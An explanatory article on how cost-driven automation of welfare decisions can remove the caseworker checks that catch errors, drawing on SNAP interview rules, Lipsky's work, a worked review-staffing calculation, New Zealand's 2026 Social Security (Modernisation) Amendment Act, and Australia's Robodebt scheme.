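# When cost savings from automation displace the human services meant to oversee it

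## What caseworkers and clinicians check, and what oversight requires

Governments, insurers and charities use software to help decide who receives benefits, care or treatment, and how much. Automated decision-making means that software makes a decision about a person without substantial human involvement. The software may follow fixed rules or be a trained model. Organisations adopt it partly for speed and consistency and partly to save money. Pay is most of the cost of running these services, so most of the saving comes from employing fewer people.

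Caseworkers and clinicians also catch mistakes. Casework involves gathering facts about one person's situation, judging them and acting on them, so staff see the evidence that would show a result to be wrong. Human oversight means people noticing, stopping and correcting a system's errors. In welfare and health care, a good deal of it has come from staff whose job descriptions never mentioned it. An organisation that automates the work and lets the staff go can lose this protection just as it starts to depend on the software.

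### The checks inside an ordinary claim

Suppose a woman in the United States applies for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), a food benefit that more than 37 million people received in March 2026 (ABC News, *Dozens of states could face new costs because of high error rates*, 2026). Her form shows wages of $1,300 a month against rent and bills of $1,600. Before the state can decide, a caseworker must offer her an interview. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) oversees the programme, and its *State SNAP Interview Toolkit* (2023) instructs workers to resolve unclear answers with the applicant instead of reading the form back to her. When expenses exceed income, the worker asks how the household covers the gap. A sister may help with the rent, or the applicant may have left out a second job or mistyped a digit, and each answer could lead to a different benefit amount.

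The state's computer may also compare her wages with other records and find a higher figure. A mismatch does not show which record is wrong. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2018), the agency may resolve it through a "collateral contact", someone outside the household who can confirm the facts. For example, the worker might call the employer and learn that the higher figure includes wages from a job the applicant left in the spring.

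Application forms can miss information that caseworkers need. SNAP's work rules exempt people who are unfit for work or who look after a child under six, but USDA warns that applications may not make such circumstances clear. It adds that caseworkers find physical or mental fitness harder to judge by telephone than in person. If an applicant keeps losing her train of thought, or starts to cry when discussing rent, the caseworker has a reason to ask about her health and mention other services.

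Applying the rules also takes judgement. A household that refuses to cooperate has its application denied at once, while one that misses an appointment may rebook. Somebody has to decide which has happened, and USDA forbids a denial for refusal if there is any doubt. The state must offer an applicant an interview before turning her down, even if her form suggests that she is ineligible, because people leave things out or misread the questions. An interview therefore comes before most adverse decisions, meaning those that refuse, cut or end help or claim money back.

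Therapists and helpline workers make the same kind of checks. A client's mood questionnaire shows an improvement on last month, but the therapist hears a flat voice, notices that the client no longer mentions his partner, and asks him directly about suicide. A helpline worker taking a routine question about debt may hear slurred speech and drop the script. Both notice in the course of looking after someone that the person doesn't match the score or the script, and neither would call this checking data.

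That is also why planners overlook it. A manager can count interviews and estimate their cost, but can't count the wrong refusals that a question prevented. *Assessment of the Contributions of an Interview to SNAP Eligibility* (Rowe, Gothro and colleagues, 2015) puts a SNAP interview at 15 to 30 minutes, plus time for scheduling and reminders. The cost is becoming more visible, since the states' share of SNAP's administrative costs rose from 50 to 75 percent in October 2026. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for overseeing AI systems, holds that oversight "does not arise incidentally" and that organisations must assign it to named people. This is sound advice, but some checks in welfare offices did arise incidentally, and those are the easiest to lose because they have no budget line and it is nobody's job to defend them.

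### Lipsky on frontline discretion

*Street-Level Bureaucracy* (Lipsky, 1980) is the best-known account of this kind of work. The political scientist Michael Lipsky called public workers such as teachers, police officers, social workers, judges and health workers "street-level bureaucrats" because they deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion over what happens to them. He argued that their daily decisions together make up the policy that citizens actually receive, whatever the legislature wrote.

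Managers keep trying to narrow this discretion, but Lipsky thought they could never remove it. Many situations are too complicated to reduce to a set format, and others call for a response to the person that no one can write down in advance. More rules do not necessarily help, because a welfare department's regulations may be so long and contradictory that staff can only apply them selectively. He also observed that these services consist largely of salaries, so a city in financial trouble looks for savings there.

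In one of his cases, clinicians bent a rule that did not suit their patients. US veterans' hospitals could not treat outpatients unless they were awaiting admission. Doctors seem to have used this exception for patients they never expected to admit. When the system began to allow outpatient care, one hospital took 148 patients into the new programme in five months, while the number under the old exception fell from 122 to 73. The workaround had helped patients, and it was also evidence that the rule was wrong.

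Staff can also use the same freedom to treat people unfairly. To integrate its housing projects by race, the Boston Housing Authority adopted a rule in 1968 that staff could offer applicants places only in the three projects with the highest vacancy rates. Some employees preferred to keep serving elderly, poor white tenants in the better projects. They told favoured applicants how to qualify as emergencies and processed everyone else routinely, and files went missing. Lipsky's account includes this case as well as the hospitals, so it supports only a qualified defence of caseworkers.

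Accounts differ on how much of this discretion survives. *Professionals, discretion and public sector reform in the UK*, which draws mainly on research about teachers and social workers, concludes that reform has left professionals with much less power to make their own rules. *Street Level Bureaucracy and the Corrupted World of Management* reports that some commentators go further and think procedures, budgets and surveillance have ended frontline discretion altogether. If these commentators are right, software often arrives in offices where managers have already removed part of the human check, and comparing offices before and after automation will understate how much checking has been lost.

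### Five things an overseer needs

A person in the room is not enough. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) argues that someone oversees a system effectively if and only if four conditions hold. The person must have the power to change what happens (causal power), know enough about the system and the situation (epistemic access), be in command of their own attention and actions (self-control), and intend to do the job properly (fitting intentions). *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) links these conditions to practical matters such as training, job design and time pressure. For a benefit office or a clinic they come down to five resources, which together make up its oversight capacity:

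- Staff numbers. Someone has to be free to look. In one state's system a single SNAP worker had more than 2,000 assigned tasks, according to U.S. Digital Response's *SNAP Payment Accuracy Playbook*, which comes from an organisation that helps governments with technology.
- Time on each case, enough to read the file, ask a question and wait for the answer. Haste encourages automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough scrutiny, and Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward exactly that.
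- Skill at recognising a wrong result. People keep this skill by doing the work. Deskilling is its loss once a system does the work instead.
- Information about both the person and the system: what data went in, and how they produced the result. Overseers miss warning signs when these are late, hidden or scattered, and SNAP workers commonly juggle more than a dozen systems and manuals to finish one case.
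- Authority to act on what they find. The strongest form is an override, the power to replace a system's result with one's own decision.

A surplus of one resource does not make up for a lack of another. A skilled assessor with a full hour cannot stop a bad result without the power to override it, and an official who has every legal power but only forty seconds per file will rarely find a reason to use it. Gaube and colleagues call the outcome an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to prevent it. Intentions also matter, because a reviewer with all five resources can still approve cases without checking them properly. An employer probably influences this more than it admits, through its targets and its treatment of people who object.

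### Where errors get caught

An error costs least to fix when it is caught while the applicant is still on the telephone, before anyone has lost money. *Section 2* of U.S. Digital Response's playbook, which covers what states can do now, rates catching errors before benefits go out as their most valuable opportunity. It is hard to know which cases deserve a second look, but a caseworker who talks to every applicant partly avoids that problem by noticing odd answers.

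The next check is sign-off. In some states, a second person reviews new employees' cases before certifying them, according to USDA's *Keys to Payment Accuracy*. The guide also treats quality reviews as on-the-job training, so an office that drops them to save time loses a way to train its staff. With automated systems, sign-off usually means having a human in the loop, a person who must approve or may change an output before it takes effect. This reviewer generally sees the file but not the applicant, and can find a mistake in the file more easily than a fact missing from it.

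After the decision, the burden of getting an error corrected shifts to the person affected. Internal reviews by the body that made the decision and appeals to an outside tribunal or court normally begin only when someone complains. That person must notice the error, understand the letter, meet the deadline and manage without the money in the meantime. The people who have the most trouble doing this are often the ones whose difficulties a caseworker would have spotted in the interview.

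Outside audits don't depend on someone filing a complaint. SNAP's audits are unusually thorough. The Code of Federal Regulations bars anyone from auditing a decision if they took part in it, discussed it with the staff involved or know the people concerned. States together re-examine about 50,000 cases a year, according to USDA's *SNAP Quality Control*, and federal staff review a portion of those again. But the average state reviews only about 1,000 cases, according to the National Governors Association's *Key Takeaways*, and the federal findings come after the state has finished its own. The sample misses nearly every household with a wrong payment. The payment error rate, the program's headline figure, also omits application denials, according to *What to Know About the SNAP PER* (2026) from APHSA, the association of state human services agencies.

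Early and late checks also depend on each other. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, which corrects a single output, from systemic oversight, which repairs the system that produced it. They describe front-line staff passing warnings from one to the other. A caseworker who sees the same absurd wage figure six times in a week can report a pattern that the six applicants, who each see only their own case, have no way of noticing.

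### Assisting, replacing and reducing the human role

How much of this survives automation depends on what people still do. Some software assists a person, as in one of Gaube and colleagues' examples, where a program marks suspect regions on a head scan and estimates the probability of a bleed, but the radiologist still reads the images and can overrule it. Other software replaces the person, as when Australia's Robodebt scheme sent welfare debt notices without human involvement in individual cases. Some software keeps the person in a reduced role. In *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*, Davy (2026) contrasts Robodebt with Australia's aged care assessments, where an assessor still visits the older person at home but may change the algorithm's result only in a few listed circumstances.

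The reduced role is easy to mistake for assistance because a professional talks with a client in both, but the professional's findings can change the outcome only in assistance. The same program can also move from one category to another without any change to its code if managers withdraw the override or double the caseload.

### Human casework also fails

Human casework also has errors and delays. SNAP relies on caseworkers, and USDA (2026) put its national payment error rate for fiscal 2025 at 10.62 percent, including both overpayments and underpayments. The rate ranged from about 2.5 percent in South Dakota to over 23 percent in Alaska, and mistakes by staff and applicants accounted for most of the errors. Rowe and colleagues found that Utah processed only 79.4 percent of applications on time for the group that had the normal interview. Errors can also fall unevenly, as in Boston's housing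 office.

Two states have tested dropping the interview, and the results are awkward for its defenders. From September 2012 to November 2013, Oregon dropped it in five counties and Utah dropped it for about a fifth of its cases, chosen at random. Rowe and colleagues found no clear savings. Utah's workers took nearly twice as long over an application without an interview, mostly because verifying information took more effort, and in Oregon some of the work moved to front-desk staff. The timings come from only 43 workers. But in both states, the share of cases with an error was lower than the state's usual rate.

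That last finding has limits, because the reviewers worked by telephone, on a different schedule from the ordinary audits, and looked only at active cases, so they could not count an applicant wrongly turned away as an error. Approval rates for applicants with earnings fell by 5.3 percentage points in Oregon and 4.1 in Utah. More of these applicants may have been ineligible, or they may have needed a conversation to explain irregular wages, and the approval rates alone don't show which. Still, the trial is good evidence that states can keep payments accurate without a compulsory interview for everyone. It is much weaker evidence that they can do without caseworkers, because caseworkers in both states still contacted applicants when something on a form looked wrong, most often about earnings.

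## How a savings plan cuts the cost of checking

An organisation that wants to automate casework usually has to show its funders that the change will pay for itself. The core of the business case is a short calculation:

Net saving = cost of staff hours removed − cost of the system − cost of review

Planners estimate how many hours staff spend on the task, how many of those hours the software will take over, and what an hour of staff time costs. The software's cost covers building or buying it, running it, and updating it whenever the rules change. The cost of review is mostly reviewers' pay.

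A hypothetical benefit agency makes 100,000 decisions a year. Software saves half an hour of staff time on each, worth $2.5 million a year at $50 an hour. The system costs $1 million a year, and ten reviewers, each working 1,500 hours a year at the same hourly rate, cost another $750,000. The agency therefore expects to save a net $750,000 a year.

Now suppose the finance ministry wants larger savings. The agency has already counted the hours the software saves, and a contract fixes the system's price, so review is the easiest cost to cut. Keeping two reviewers instead of ten saves another $600,000 and raises the projected saving to $1.35 million. The projection shows no harm from this cut because it doesn't account for errors.

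### A worked example of the cut

Of the invented agency's 100,000 decisions, 20,000 are adverse and 2,000 of those are wrong. Its reviewers look only at adverse decisions. With two reviewers instead of ten, the time for each review falls from 45 minutes to 9, which is enough to read a summary but rarely enough to phone the applicant and wait for an answer.

If ten reviewers catch 70 percent of the wrong decisions and two catch 20 percent, cutting the staff from ten to two raises the number that stand from 600 to 1,600. The agency saves $600,000, but the cut loses money if the additional 1,000 errors cost more than $600 each on average. Before the cut, the agency was spending 12 hours of reviewers' time on each extra error it caught. That is poor value if the typical error delays a small supplement by a week, and very good value if it makes a family lose its home.

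The break-even figure moves a long way when the assumptions change:

| Assumption (invented figures) | Extra wrong decisions that stand | Break-even cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 1,000 | $600 |
| Share of errors caught falls only from 70% to 60% | 200 | $3,000 |
| 1,000 adverse decisions are wrong, not 2,000 | 500 | $1,200 |
| 4,000 adverse decisions are wrong | 2,000 | $300 |
| An hour of staff time costs $80 | 1,000 | $960 |

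An agency knows its pay rates, so it can state the saving to the dollar. It is much less likely to know how many adverse decisions are wrong or how many of those its reviewers catch, because someone would have to re-examine a sample of the decisions that the reviewers passed. The cut may be sensible if the software makes very few mistakes or if two reviewers can pick out the riskiest cases, but nobody can tell without such a sample.

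### Costs that fall later or on someone else

The $600 threshold also depends on whose costs count. Claimants are the first to lose money and time, through late fees, borrowing, missed rent and hours on the telephone. Some never complain, and their losses never show up in any public budget. Others go to a food bank or a hospital that had no say in the staffing decision.

The agency pays for internal reviews, though the cost often falls on a different team and in a later year. Tribunals, courts and legal aid usually have their own budgets. Litigation is rarer and slower, but one ruling can require an agency to reopen every case of the same kind, long after the officials who claimed the saving have left their posts. The new cost is the work of finding the people affected and calculating what the agency owes each of them. Repaying withheld benefits is not really a new cost, since the agency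 owed that money all along.

Wrongful refusals can make the plan look better. If each of the 1,000 extra errors withheld $400 in benefits, the agency's accounts would show benefit spending down by $400,000, on top of the $600,000 saved on staff. Any business case therefore needs to list the two reductions separately, because lower benefit spending may reflect better accuracy or more wrongful refusals, and the total alone cannot show which.

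### What New Zealand's 2026 Act permits

New Zealand is partway through a plan that combines both kinds of saving. Its Ministry of Social Development, which pays the country's benefits, already automated some decisions. The Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Act 2026 lets it approve an automated system for any decision it makes under the welfare laws it administers, and under assistance programmes that are not based in legislation. The *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill*, published by New Zealand Legislation, repealed an earlier list of subjects on which the ministry could use automation.

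The Act also adds childcare subsidies, payments for orphans and other benefits to the list that the ministry must review at least every 52 weeks. Software can continue a payment if the client confirms that nothing has changed, or suspend it if the client does not reply in time. The ministry cancels the benefit if the client still has not replied after another eight weeks, or two years for public pensions.

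Work and Income, the ministry's benefits service, says in *Modernising our processes* that the software will apply clear rules, will not be generative AI and will not replace staff where a conversation is needed. These limits are ministry policy, and the power in the Act is wider.

It does come with safeguards. The ministry may approve a system only if it is reasonably reliable and under the ministry's control, and a person must always be available to make the decision instead. Staff may replace an automated decision with one more favourable to the client, and appeal rights stay the same. The ministry must also follow a published standard covering accuracy, bias and human oversight, and consult the Privacy Commissioner and the Human Rights Commission about it.

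The Ministry of Social Development's 2025 *Regulatory Impact Statement* for the bill includes an earlier version of that standard. Its section on human oversight provides for a point of contact for clients, a way to challenge a decision and a review by a person, all after the decision has been made.

The Act does require staff to look at certain cases earlier. For example, if someone receives only supplementary help and reports no income, an employee must consider asking for more information before the payment continues, which guards against overpayment. A client who has not replied gets at least 20 working days' notice where practicable and may get more time, but software can suspend the payment without an employee first finding out why the client did not reply.

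### Where the projected savings come from

The Ministry of Social Development's disclosure statement for the *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026) forecasts net savings of NZ$158 million over five years from the whole automation package in the 2025 Budget, which includes the related Social Security (Mandatory Reviews) Amendment Act 2025. The ministry's *Updating Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Use in MSD Processes* shows savings rising from $21 million in 2026/27 to $53 million the next year and $84 million in 2028/29, against capital spending of $8.3 million.

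Only about $20.5 million of this comes from the 2026 Act, all of it from one change. Previously, if a caregiver did not answer the ministry's letter about a child turning 18, the child stayed on the caregiver's benefit until the end of the year. Now the child comes off the benefit at 18 unless the caregiver shows that the child is still studying and financially dependent. The impact statement warned that this might be less efficient for staff, who must decide how long to keep each child on the benefit when a caregiver replies. The saving therefore comes from lower benefit spending. Some of it will be money that families had no right to, and some may come from caregivers who were entitled to it but missed the letter.

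The forecast savings for the wider package include the effect of more eligibility checks, more accurate payments, and more suspensions and cancellations. The ministry blacked out the total in the published impact statement. A Newsroom headline quoted by Edlin (2026) put the fall in benefit payments at $55 million, which may cover more than the 2026 Act.

The impact statement's staff figures are mostly estimates of people the ministry would otherwise have to hire. Automating the treatment of some child support payments avoided about 150 full-time posts. Manually granting the Winter Energy Payment, a heating subsidy for more than 900,000 people, would take about 600 staff a day for eight weeks. The ministry put the IT cost at about $5.3 million for the regular reviews and $0.3 million for the change at age 18. It also said it could not proceed unless Cabinet reinvested some of the savings in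 staff and IT, so the 2025 plan did not depend on dismissing caseworkers.

The ministry's plans for checking were more modest. It considered having outsiders test whether its automated processes met the standard, but decided against it, partly because of the cost and a shortage of skilled reviewers. Its own teams test the processes at least once every three years. According to the impact statement, some disabled people would struggle to meet deadlines and carers could lose payments, but the ministry said it could not fully quantify the effects of several options.

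### The minister's case and the objections

Louise Upston, the social development minister, said that automating straightforward decisions would "free up time for case managers to engage better with clients" and help them move into work. She also expected fewer delays, errors and unnecessary debts, according to 1News' *Govt lauds new law allowing AI to make benefit decisions*. Good evidence supports part of this. Few people would want 600 employees to spend eight weeks granting a heating payment that software can grant. The Budget package also took automation out of some processes, including food and dental grants, to give staff a larger role.

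In the National Party statement *Improving welfare system efficiency*, Upston stressed that the bill did not change who was eligible for help. Benefit spending can still drop, because more payments now stop when a client fails to reply.

The objections concerned both the power and the process. The government introduced the bill on 28 May 2026, and Parliament passed it the next day under urgency, which lets MPs skip the usual public hearings. New Zealand Parliament's *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026) records royal assent on 4 June. Helen White, a Labour MP, complained that redactions in the impact statement hid the problem the bill was meant to solve. Other opposition MPs cited Robodebt, which Australian officials had also justified with projected savings.

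Before the bill reached Parliament, the Privacy Commissioner's office supported the stronger safeguards but remained concerned about such a general power, and an official committee on legislative design advised the Ministry of Social Development on the power's risks. The ministry answered that the new safeguards were robust enough. But its own quality panel found that the later *Addendum to Regulatory Impact Statement Automated decision making in the welfare system* only partially met the required standard, because consultation had been limited. In the addendum, officials acknowledged constraints of time and funding.

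The union's objection was chiefly about jobs. In the Public Service Association's *Government Cuts* (2026), national secretary Fleur Fitzsimons welcomed AI that makes public servants more productive but argued that no country has evidence that AI can replace them on the scale the government planned. She cited a report by the Maxim Institute, a conservative think tank, which recommended that AI support rather than replace human judgement in decisions that affect people's rights.

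Upston and the union could both be right about what the software can do. They disagree mainly about the hours it frees, which become time with clients only if the ministry keeps enough staff to use them.

### The planned job cuts

In May 2026, days before the bill passed, the government announced it would cut 8,700 jobs from the core public service by 2029. RNZ's *How to cut public sector jobs?* (2026) examined 16 official documents leading up to the decision. Officials had been working towards a workforce of 60,000 when the public service minister told them to consider 55,000 as a starting point. They replied that this could increase the risks to performance and suggested allowing two more years. Brian Roche, head of the Public Service Commission, backed the faster timetable and said that timetable would need a much more aggressive approach to AI.

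In a business case, an agency would normally estimate what software can do and then work out how many staff it needs. Here the headcount target came early, and AI was needed to help make it workable. RNZ found scores of pages of advice about the target but little detailed modelling of the savings or of the cost of using more AI. Ministers said the cuts would fall on back-office jobs. The commission warned them that many of those jobs support frontline services, so losing them could affect both service and the adoption of new technology.

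By October the government had told agency heads to model 15 percent staff cuts, and Cabinet papers suggested that more than 11,000 jobs might go, as Tilo reported in *NZ public service chiefs told to model 15% staff cuts* (2026). The Greens promised to reverse the plan, according to the Public Service Association's *PSA says Greens public service announcement necessary to start rebuild* (2026). After the election on 7 November, with a caretaker government in office, the commission proposed cutting permanent roles from 158 to 113 in the Government Digital Delivery Agency, which leads the public service's use of digital technology. Those figures come from the union and were reported in *Public Service Commission plans to cut nearly a third* (2026) by News Wire, an outlet that uses AI to write articles.

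Most of these cuts are still proposals, but the Ministry of Social Development had already lost more than 700 roles by September, almost a tenth of its workforce, according to the Public Service Association's *MSD errors just the beginning as the impact of cuts is felt* (2026).

### What has happened so far

The 2026 Act is only beginning to take effect, so the savings are still forecasts. The New Zealand Gazette's *Notice Under the Social Security Act 2018* records that the ministry approved automated reviews of two children's benefits from 1 July, partly to reduce the burden on staff. The change at age 18 began on 4 September, and the new rules on medical evidence were due to start on 30 November.

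The related 2025 law has a longer record. Parliament also passed it under urgency, as Oliver noted in *What's going on at the MSD?* (2026), and in March 2026 the Ministry of Social Development began asking about 330,000 clients a year to confirm their circumstances. The ministry's earlier analysis, *RIS Introducing mandatory reviews*, listed improved accuracy among its assumptions.

The Ministry of Social Development expected about a third of those who replied to report a change, but around 80 percent did, according to its *Findings of review into suspension of some payments* (2026). Each change took staff longer to process. As the backlog grew, the ministry wrongly suspended payments to 2,460 people on a main benefit and 11,990 receiving supplementary help. A system that stops payments automatically at a deadline can cut off someone who has replied if staff have not processed the reply by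 then.

Some clients got their payments back before the next one was due. Arrears averaged $390 for main benefits and $140 for supplementary help, but those figures measure only the money that arrived late, not any debts clients took on or bills they missed while they waited.

A separate error affected 16,270 pensioners and veterans. The 2025 law lacked a clause to protect their Winter Energy Payment if they missed the deadline for a reply, so the ministry stopped paying it. Waatea News' *MSD KNEW WITHIN TWO DAYS* reports that frontline staff raised the alarm almost immediately. News Wire's *Winter energy payment error was raised inside MSD in April* (2026) dates the first query to 30 April, two days after the season's payments began, and reports that senior leaders did not learn the full extent until 13 August. Staff who asked were told that the system was working as the law required. This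 answer was technically correct, but it left the mistake in place for most of the winter.

The union blames the job cuts for all these errors. The ministry's review attributes them to a clause missing from the law and a poor forecast of the workload. Staff cuts cannot explain the missing clause. Employees noticed it, but their warnings did not reach anyone with the authority to act. The union's argument is stronger for the backlog, since an office with spare staff can absorb a bad forecast more easily. However, the published figures do not show how many suspensions keeping the lost posts would have prevented.

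Staff went through 51,000 client files one at a time to find the people affected by the backlog. If each file took ten minutes, that is 8,500 hours, or five to six of the staff-years in the invented example. The ministry has since assigned more resources to the reviews and expects them to take less staff time once the first year's checks are complete.

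## Robodebt: debts raised without a compliance officer

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which New Zealand's opposition MPs held up as a warning, ran from 2015 to 2019. The Department of Human Services, which ran the Centrelink benefits service, used it to try to recover money from people it suspected of under-reporting their wages. The government later refunded about 381,000 of them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry under Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. Its findings allow a comparison rare among automation projects, because the department handled the same kind of wage discrepancy first with investigating officers, then with officers applying a new rule, and finally mostly with software.

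### How officers checked a discrepancy

In the older process, the department also used a computer to compare the wages recipients had declared with the figures their employers had given the Australian Taxation Office. It then picked out the files with the largest discrepancies and strongest signs of overpayment, about 20,000 a year, and passed them to compliance officers.

According to the commission's overview in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), an officer next read the file and contacted the recipient to see whether there was a simple explanation. If there wasn't, the officer required the employer to supply more specific pay records. The department might raise a debt, or formally demand repayment, only after these steps.

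Those pay records mattered because Australian law bases benefits on what a person earns in each fortnight (two weeks), so that people get help in any fortnight when they have no pay. The tax office's figure usually covered a much longer period, often a whole financial year. Dividing an annual figure evenly across the fortnights is known as income averaging. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), officers seldom did this, and usually with the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the pay had been regular.

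This was careful work, and it left most discrepancies unexamined. Managers under pressure to find savings saw those unexamined files as uncollected money.

### What the automated process did

In early 2015 the department proposed to pursue 866,857 possible overpayments from the three financial years between July 2010 and June 2013. At 20,000 files a year, its officers would have needed 43 years. The new process worked like this:

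1. A letter told the person about the discrepancy and directed them to a website to explain it.
2. The website showed the employer's name, the total earnings and the period the employer had given, and asked the person to confirm or correct them.
3. If the person did not reply, gave an explanation that the system did not accept, or confirmed the figures, the software averaged the earnings over the fortnights in that period.
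4. If the average for a fortnight was more than the person could earn on a full benefit, the software calculated an overpayment. The department could add a 10 percent penalty.
5. The department took the money from the person's current benefit or tax refund, or arranged repayments. It sent debt collectors after people who did not respond.

Confirming the figures could catch out people who answered honestly. Many agreed with the total because it was what they had earned that year, and the screen showed no warning that the software would then spread it over months when they had not worked.

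### How averaging creates a false debt

Suppose a benefit pays $550 a fortnight, reduced by 50 cents for each dollar the recipient earns above $100 that fortnight. (The rules and figures in this example are invented.) A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the financial year and claims nothing. She then loses her job and claims the benefit for the other 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no earnings.

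A woman works for part of a year, and her employer tells the tax office that she earned $26,000. The software divides this by 26 and counts $1,000 as her income for every fortnight of the year, including those she spent out of work.

| While she was on the benefit | What happened | What averaging assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | $550 | $100 |
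| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | $7,150 | $1,300 |
| Benefit paid | $7,150 | $7,150 |
| Apparent debt | $0 | $5,850 |

With the penalty, the department would demand $6,435 from someone who owed nothing. The annual total and everything she had declared were correct, but the software had the timing wrong. An officer could have corrected that with one call to the employer.

If the employer had reported the exact dates she worked, averaging would have placed all her wages in the first half of the year and produced no debt. But employers only had to state the financial year. Even exact dates wouldn't have been enough for a casual worker whose shifts varied from week to week.

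The department had evidence of the problem before it launched the scheme. In 2014 it compared averaged debts with debts that staff had calculated manually, and the two differed in just over 95 percent of cases, according to the Attorney-General's Department. That percentage doesn't measure the size of the differences, but it should have shown that averaging could not replace an investigation.

### Why the savings depended on removing people

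The department expected most cases to run entirely online, with little or no human involvement on its side. The Royal Commission found that the predicted savings depended on this.

Most of those savings were supposed to come from the debts, not from staff hours. But an officer's time can cost more than a small debt is worth, so the department could pursue hundreds of thousands of small discrepancies only if each one took almost no staff time.

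The design kept recipients away from staff. Drawing on what they called "behavioural insights", employees left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. The department told its compliance officers to direct people to the website.

Robodebt also shifted the burden of proof to recipients. Officers had once used legal powers to get pay records from employers. Now recipients had to find the records themselves, for work done up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had gone out of business, and some recipients were on bad terms with a former boss or did not want that boss to learn they had claimed benefits.

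In May and June 2015 the department ran pilots with 2,600 recipients. Only about 40 percent made contact, far fewer than the budget plans had assumed. Officials drafted a brief on the pilots for the head of the department, but a manager stopped it from going forward.

If a person did not reply, a compliance officer could still ask their employer. The automated process instead averaged the person's income, so the pilots suggested that most people would face a debt based on averaging. New Zealand's benefit reviews also act when a person does not reply, but they stop a current payment. Robodebt pursued people who had left the benefit system years before, and the department often wrote to an old address or to an online account they no longer checked.

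The online system began full operation in September 2016 and was soon sending 20,000 notices a week, as many as the number of cases officers had once investigated in a year. By late January 2017 the department had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, 76 percent of those in the online programme, according to the overview in Tasmanian Times.

### What compliance staff saw

Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, objected to the scheme before the website existed. Staff had been running a manual version since July 2015, relying on the tax figures whenever a recipient did not respond. Macdonald (2023) recounts in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* that in early 2016 Taylor wrote to her supervisor and an internal help desk that officers were being asked to "ignore evidence that no debt exists", which she called fraudulent.

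In January 2017, as newspapers ran many stories about false debts, the head of the department, Kathryn Campbell, emailed staff that the department had not changed how it assessed income or calculated debts. Taylor replied that Campbell was being misled. The Canberra Times reports that senior officials then met Taylor and assured her that they were considering her suggestions. Taylor retired that July, convinced that nothing would change. The Royal Commission found that Campbell had failed to engage with Taylor's concerns.

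In January 2017 the activist group GetUp! released a letter from an anonymous compliance officer, who claimed that staff were ordered not to fix wrong debts, even when they had evidence, and that supervisors rejected the work of those who did. The New Daily reported the claims in *Centrelink officers told to chase debts they know are wrong* (2017), and Centrelink denied them. According to SBS's *Reports Centrelink staff is being asked not to fix debt errors*, the officer also wrote that staff could correct a mistake only if the recipient pointed it out, and could not consider payslips the recipient had already sent in.

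In *They don't care about average Australians*, published in the Daily Liberal and the Blue Mountains Gazette, a longtime employee recalled how managers justified moving staff off one of the department's income and debt teams. They said the computer process would be more efficient and less prone to error. When staff warned about wrong debts, they were told that "computers and data can't be wrong", according to the article.

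Anonymous accounts deserve some caution, and the commission did not assume that the staff who gave evidence were typical. But Taylor had made the same central complaint under her own name a year before the letter appeared. If the letter is accurate, officers could still recognise a false debt and sometimes had the proof on file, but the department had taken away their authority to act on it.

Some staff told the commission that frontline workers and their bosses knew the debt recovery was illegal (Johnson, 2023). Taylor's messages are better evidence that staff knew individual debts were wrong than that they understood the law.

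### Staffing during and after the scheme

The department soon needed people in the process again. Recipients had trouble uploading documents, the website sometimes went down, and debt notices did not explain how the software had calculated the debt. To handle the resulting enquiries, the department brought in many workers on short-term contracts.

Renée Leon, who took over from Campbell in September 2017, told the commission that the government had to give up the idea that nearly all reviews would happen online. The government did not want to hire more permanent public servants, so in 2018 the department turned to labour-hire firms for temporary workers.

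This restored some of the staffing but not the officers' original role. The earlier officers had investigated discrepancies before a debt was raised, while many of the new workers explained debts, or helped people contest them, after the software had calculated them. Some staff told the commission that they lacked training and felt unprepared for distressed callers, including people who talked about suicide.

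In November 2023 a new government accepted 56 recommendations from the inquiry and set aside $22 million over four years to carry them out. Bill Shorten, the government services minister, described thousands of permanent public service positions as a way of putting "the 'human' back into human services", according to InDaily Queensland's *Government follows robodebt report in full, meaning more humans at Centrelink* (2023).

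Several recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme concern the checks that the scheme lost. The commission called for more social workers and more face-to-face help for vulnerable people. It also said the benefits agency should consult frontline staff when designing a programme and have a process for responding to what they report. It recommended that officials document the assumptions behind projected savings and give them to the finance department to test.

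### What the scheme cost

The 2015 budget put the savings from a package of welfare compliance measures at A$1.7 billion over five years. Most of this was to come from the scheme that became Robodebt. Later budgets extended the scheme to more years of past income, and its total budgeted savings reached A$4.772 billion.

The commission estimated that Robodebt actually saved $406 million. According to the Attorney-General's Department, running, suspending and winding back the scheme cost $971 million, for a net loss of $565 million.

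The shortfall arose partly because officials had overestimated both the number of debts and their average size. They assumed that large debts lay behind the hundreds of thousands of discrepancies remaining from earlier years. But officers had already investigated the most promising 20,000 or so files from each year, and the commission thought those had probably yielded most of the money. The people who selected and worked on those files were well placed to know that the rest might be worth little.

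In 2020 the government announced that it would refund repayments on averaged debts and cancel the unpaid amounts. The commission put the refunds at $746 million and the debts written off at $1.751 billion. A class action settlement added $112 million in compensation, but more than half of the recipients got less than $300 each, according to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*.

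In June 2026 a Federal Court judge approved a further settlement of $548.5 million, including $475 million for about 125,000 people, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). The earlier agreement did not account for what the Royal Commission later uncovered. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that the government then planned a law to keep the payouts from being taxed or reducing anyone's benefits.

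SBS News puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. That is close to the sum of the written-off debts and the two settlements, so it probably includes money the government had no right to claim. Adding only the 2026 settlement to the commission's net loss gives a more conservative figure of about $1.1 billion. Both figures are higher than the amount the scheme recovered.

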